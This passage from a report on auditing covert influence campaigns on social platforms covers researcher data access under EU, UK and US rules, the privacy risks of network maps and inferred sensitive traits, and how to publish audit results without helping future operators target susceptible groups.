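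An auditor could justify a request more easily by asking for less data. Instead of supplying every user's feed, the platform could divide the population into tenths by number of ties and report the number of people, direct impressions and relayed impressions in each. The auditor could then compare people with many ties to people with few, but could not check the platform's calculations or measure how concentrated impressions were among individuals. A second table, with people ranked by impressions received, would show that concentration without naming anyone. If a campaign ran on several platforms, the auditor would have to apply separately for data from each, so linking one person's exposure across them would remain difficult.

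Researchers have had access to public data for longer, but that access varies by platform. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reports that Bluesky has an open API, TikTok requires an application, and X charges for data except in the cases that the DSA covers. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission fined X €120 million for failings that included insufficient access for researchers. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their obligations. Better access would make it easier to find a campaign's posts and count their total views, but those totals would still not show whether the posts had reached a few people or many.

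Researchers outside the EU can apply under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU. The Act would therefore be little help in auditing an operation aimed only at Kenya or the Central African Republic. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make rules requiring online services to give researchers information about online safety. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that independent researchers need such data to establish whether new protections work. Access became harder after Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill senators introduced in 2023, would create a process for vetted access similar to the EU's.

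### The privacy cost of a network map

A network map includes people who never agreed to take part. If 500 volunteers each donate a list of 150 contacts, the researchers may learn about tens of thousands of other people. Removing names gives only limited protection, because an unusual pattern of ties can identify someone. In the kite network, anyone who knew the group would recognize Heather as the only person who connects the cluster to the tail.

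Comparing exposure by religion, ethnicity, health or politics carries a further risk. Platforms often do not know these traits, but an auditor could guess them from people's friends or the accounts they follow. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) raise concerns about the accuracy of such inferences when platforms use them to recommend content, and note that the DSA bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. An auditor who built the same profiles to detect unfair exposure would create some of the risks these rules are meant to prevent.

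Guessing people's group membership can also hide the inequality that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population, and its members received 8 messages each while everyone else received 2. If software classifies 90% of each group correctly, only about a third of the people it assigns to the minority will belong to it. The assigned group's average will be about 3.9 messages, compared with 2.0 for the rest, so a fourfold difference will look like a twofold one. The audit would then have produced a misleading result and taken some privacy from the people the software mislabelled.

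Asking a smaller number of volunteers about their own traits is more accurate and less intrusive. Eady and colleagues did this when they compared exposure by political party. But it brings back the sampling problem, especially for small minorities. A first audit can reasonably compare people by number of ties, which requires no guesses about their beliefs or identity. It can add sensitive traits only if there is evidence that the campaign singled out a particular group.

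### Could an audit help the next campaign?

The simulated campaigns in *IO Factory* begin with reconnaissance, in which the operators summarize the population's network and susceptibility. A detailed public audit could do some of that work for a real operator. If it listed the communities where people replied most often or changed their minds, a later campaign could start there without running its own tests.

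The danger depends on what the auditor publishes. An operator would learn little from the finding that hubs received six times as many relayed messages as other people, because follower counts are often public. A map of small communities ranked by their response to a false claim would be much more useful to them. An auditor can measure who was exposed without making such a map or estimating who is easiest to persuade.

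Even exposure data can reveal something about susceptibility, since people who often respond to a campaign may receive more of its messages. The more precisely an audit describes a heavily exposed group, the more it helps both the people trying to protect that group and anyone who wants to target it again. An auditor can reduce the risk of repeat targeting by publishing results only for large groups and giving finer detail to a regulator or the platform under strict conditions. The platform could then tell the people affected that they had received a covert campaign's messages, without identifying them to anyone else.
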